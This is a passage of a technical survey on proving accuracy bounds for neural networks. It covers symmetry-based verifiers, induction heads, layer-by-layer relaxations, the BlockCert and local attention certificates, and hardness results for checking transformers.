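Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only reorder the five vectors, renaming the vectors in the sum doesn't change the total. After renaming, the ReLU contains aᵀ(b − b′), which doesn't depend on the input. If all 25 pairs are present and a is the same for each, the non-linear part of the network reduces to 25 fixed numbers.

The proof builds on this in four steps:

1. A researcher's program labels each neuron with its vectors, and the verifier builds an idealised network that has the symmetry exactly.
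2. The verifier runs the idealised network once to find the right answer's lead.
3. For each pair x and y, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pair as correct if the lead is larger than this difference.

As with the table of gaps in the sub-cubic proof, wrong labels can only lower the bound, and finding good ones doesn't count towards the proof's length.

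The third step reduces the computation. Let n be the number of group elements and m the number of neurons. Brute force computes n scores for each of n² pairs, with m operations per score, so it takes O(mn³) operations. The verifier computes the lengths of the rows of the output table once. For each pair, it multiplies the largest of these lengths by the length of the vector of neuron errors and adds a similar term for errors in the output table. This gives one limit for all n scores and takes O(mn²) operations in total. Wu and colleagues also give a looser limit that treats x and y separately, which avoids visiting every pair and takes only O(mn) operations.

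In practice, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds, a much smaller saving than the factor of 120 between the formulas. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the accuracy bound averaged 50.4%, while the true accuracy averaged 100%. About half the networks got bounds near 100%, and most of the rest got 0%. For the 55 networks that matched the explanation, the bound averaged 91.7%. In the other 45, either *a* varied between neurons or some of the 25 pairs were missing, so the renaming argument failed.

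These failures are informative because all the networks were accurate and earlier explanations seemed to fit them. Stander and colleagues had proposed that each neuron is constant on certain subsets of the group, and had supported this by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues turned that explanation into a verifier too, which gave a bound of 0% every time. They then repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on networks that add numbers modulo 53, a group with no such subsets, and the effects went in the same direction. So those experiments could not distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one. Wu and colleagues are careful not to conclude that an explanation is wrong just because its bound is 0%, since that can also result from assuming the worst more often than necessary.

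### What these two tasks leave open

In both studies, only two tokens of the input vary, so a vocabulary of v tokens gives v² inputs. Brute force is therefore already polynomial in v, and the shorter proofs lower the exponent. Neither study addresses the problem of checking vᵏ sequences, which the Max-of-K proofs had to handle. Neither study deals with softmax either, because one fixes the attention weights and the other has no attention. Combining these arguments with the Max-of-K ones would mean following every neuron's input through a softmax average over a long list, with a different worst-case filler for each neuron.

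Both explanations also depend on unusually clean mathematics. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and think it needs automated tools before it can be useful in practice. They hope some steps, such as sorting the neurons by a single variable and treating the sum over them as an integral, will carry over to MLPs without an exact formula.

### How a second layer reaches more tokens

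Stacking layers causes difficulties even without MLPs. An induction head is a mechanism in language models that continues a repeated pattern. In the list [7, 31, 12, 7], it predicts 31, because 31 followed the earlier 7. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies each token to the next position, so the position of the 31 also holds information about the 7 before it. A head in the second layer compares the last token with these copies, finds the match and attends to the 31.

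In the first layer, an attention score depends on two tokens. In the second, the score of the 31 depends on every token in the list: the 31, the copied 7, the last 7, and the 12 that the first layer copied to the last position.

This score is linear in each of the two vectors, so it would split into four terms with two tokens each if the first-layer head always attended to exactly one position. But the first layer's weights come from a softmax, so each term is multiplied by numbers that depend on all the tokens the first layer could attend to. An MLP between the layers prevents even this splitting, and the score then needs a table over all the tokens that reach it. The next table gives the sizes for a vocabulary of 64 in the most favourable case, where each layer has one head that attends to a single other position.

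| Layer | Tokens that affect one attention score | Entries in a full table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,777,216 |
| 3 | 8 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Pure sequences also stop working, because the argument for them requires that replacing a token changes only the term for its own position. With an induction head, replacing a token also changes the score of the next position. For example, in the sequence [7, 31, 7, 12, 7], the correct answer is 31 and the third and fourth tokens are fillers. The wrong answer 12 gets support because a 12 follows a 7. The pure versions are [7, 31, 12, 12, 7], where no 12 follows a 7, and [7, 31, 7, 7, 7], which has no 12. Checking only these would miss the worst case.

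### Bounding one layer at a time

A proof can bound a network's output one layer at a time, without tracking which tokens produced each vector. It starts with a simple set that contains every vector the first layer could output, such as the set defined by a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate. The next step is to compute a set that contains everything the second layer could produce from the first set, and so on to the output. This is a relaxation, since each set normally also contains vectors that no input produces. The work grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of the number of sequences.

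The drawback is that the sets don't record how numbers are related. Suppose the first layer produces two coordinates u and v that always equal the same number between −1 and 1, and the second layer computes u − v. The true result is always 0. A proof that passes on only the two ranges has to allow u = 1 and v = −1, so it can only show that the result lies between −2 and 2. The proof then has to use that range as the third layer's input, even though its entire width is error.

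How much an error can grow from one layer to the next depends on the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a general theorem and a proof of it in the proof assistant Lean. Suppose one replaces every layer i of a network with an approximation whose output is never off by more than εᵢ, and the original and the replacement both have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ. The final output is then off by at most

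Σ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later layers j)

With 12 layers, an ε of 0.01 in each, and every L equal to 1, the total is 0.12. If every L is 2, the total is about 41. The products of the L values grow exponentially with depth for the same reason that the bounds on a product of several matrices do.

Residual connections make small Lipschitz constants hard to prove. If a layer adds f(x) to its input x, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of f. This simple bound is never below 1, so it can't show that the layer shrinks errors.

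### Certificates for recorded prompts

BlockCert applies this scheme to real language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. For each layer, it produces a replacement in a simple explicit format and a file that Andric calls a certificate. The certificate records how closely the replacement matched the original on a set of prompts, and includes digital fingerprints of the data so anyone can repeat the measurement. To pass, a layer's replacement must, among other conditions, reproduce a required share of the tokens' vectors, typically 94% for large models, to within a small tolerance such as 0.01.

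On GPT-2 small, the average error across two prompts was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. On TinyLlama, with all the selected replacements, the average error per layer on difficult prompts was about 0.38, and the worst layer averaged about 2.03. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, changed by only about 0.00006.

In all the experiments, the replacement has the same architecture as the original layer and a copy of its weights, so it is a second implementation rather than a simpler explanation. The errors come from numerical differences between two programs that carry out the same calculation, and they don't measure how well a simpler explanation would match the layer.

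The theorem also requires each εᵢ to hold for every possible input vector, but the files record the largest error on the chosen prompts. Andric acknowledges this, calling the certificates empirical summaries and the global bound conditional. A Max-of-K certificate, by contrast, covers every sequence. Andric also can't prove useful Lipschitz constants for whole layers over all inputs.

### Certificates near a given input

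In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do reason about infinitely many vectors at once, but only close to a known input. They take a prompt, allow every coordinate of every token's embedding to change by up to ε, and ask whether a statement about an attention head stays true. The statement can be that the head still attends most to the same token, that certain tokens together keep at least a given share of the attention, or that the attention is spread out no more than a given amount.

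Their method reduces the loss of correlations described above by writing each coordinate as a polynomial in shared unknowns, instead of giving each its own range. If u and v both equal the same unknown, the program can compute that u − v is 0. It also keeps the constraint that attention weights sum to one. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two to both be 0.5. But because the weights sum to one, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3. The first therefore always gets the most attention.

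Products of polynomials have many terms, and carrying them through several layers soon takes too much computation. For deeper layers, the team therefore approximates all the earlier layers with one linear function around the given input and adds an allowance for the error. A strict formula for the allowance exists, but the reported multi-layer results use a tighter estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search for counterexamples across 450 combinations of input and ε found none. This is good evidence, but because the multi-layer results depend on sampling, they are weaker than those for the first layer, which rely entirely on formulas.

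In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the method adds to ordinary inspection by certifying, for some prompts, that the token a head attends to most stays the same. Earlier researchers had identified two heads, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to an earlier copy of the current token. On 60 suitable prompts, head 0.1 did this in 36 and head 0.10 in all 60. With ε at 0.0005, the team could certify the most-attended token in all 60 prompts for head 0.10, but in only one for head 0.1. At 0.001, head 0.10 still passed on 95% of the prompts, and at 0.002 it failed too.

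Larger models are harder to certify. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while the search for counterexamples suggests that up to 90.9% could be true. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration. Each of these certificates therefore covers infinitely many vectors, but only one of them, the original prompt, corresponds to text. In a separate test on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the team used regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence and so contain several real inputs. They certified between 43% and 57% of cases for one head and between 0% and 57% for another.

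These regions cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so if a model answered 60 of them correctly and a proof counted the rest as wrong, the accuracy bound would be about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Results near given inputs are useful for comparing heads, or for protecting a known input against tiny disturbances. Collecting more of them doesn't lead to a proof about all sequences without an argument, like the one for pure sequences, that a few cases cover the others.

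### What no general method can do

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's hardness result applies to testers who see only a model's behaviour, so it does not rule out an algorithm that settles such questions exactly from the weights of any transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that exact answers can be out of reach even for someone who knows every weight.

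They study transformers that read a sequence of any length and either accept or reject it. Each head attends only to the position with the highest score, a simplification of softmax known as hard attention. They ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one sequence, which they call the emptiness problem, and whether two transformers accept exactly the same sequences. Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case they require memory exponential in the size of the transformer and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time.

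The reason is that a small transformer can describe very long patterns. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers that use attention to count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, while their own size grows only polynomially with N. For N = 6, that is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Such a transformer can reject every sequence shorter than about that length, so running it on all sequences of any practical length wouldn't show whether it accepts any. It can always be translated into a finite automaton, a simpler kind of machine for which the emptiness problem is easy, but the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

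This result limits the general method, but not every proof. It concerns worst-case transformers, which training may never produce. It also assumes inputs of unlimited length. For lists of a fixed length k, brute force always works in principle, and the computation it needs is exponential in k rather than doubly exponential. Finally, the result applies to computing exact answers, whereas a program that computes lower bounds on accuracy is allowed to underestimate it.

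Even so, it limits how good such a program can be. Suppose the correct answer is always "accept" and every sequence has positive probability. A transformer's accuracy is then above zero exactly when it accepts at least one sequence. If a program C always returned a valid bound, and returned a positive one whenever the true accuracy was positive, it would solve the emptiness problem. No fast program can do this for every transformer, so any fast C for this class of models must return 0 for some transformers that are right on some inputs.
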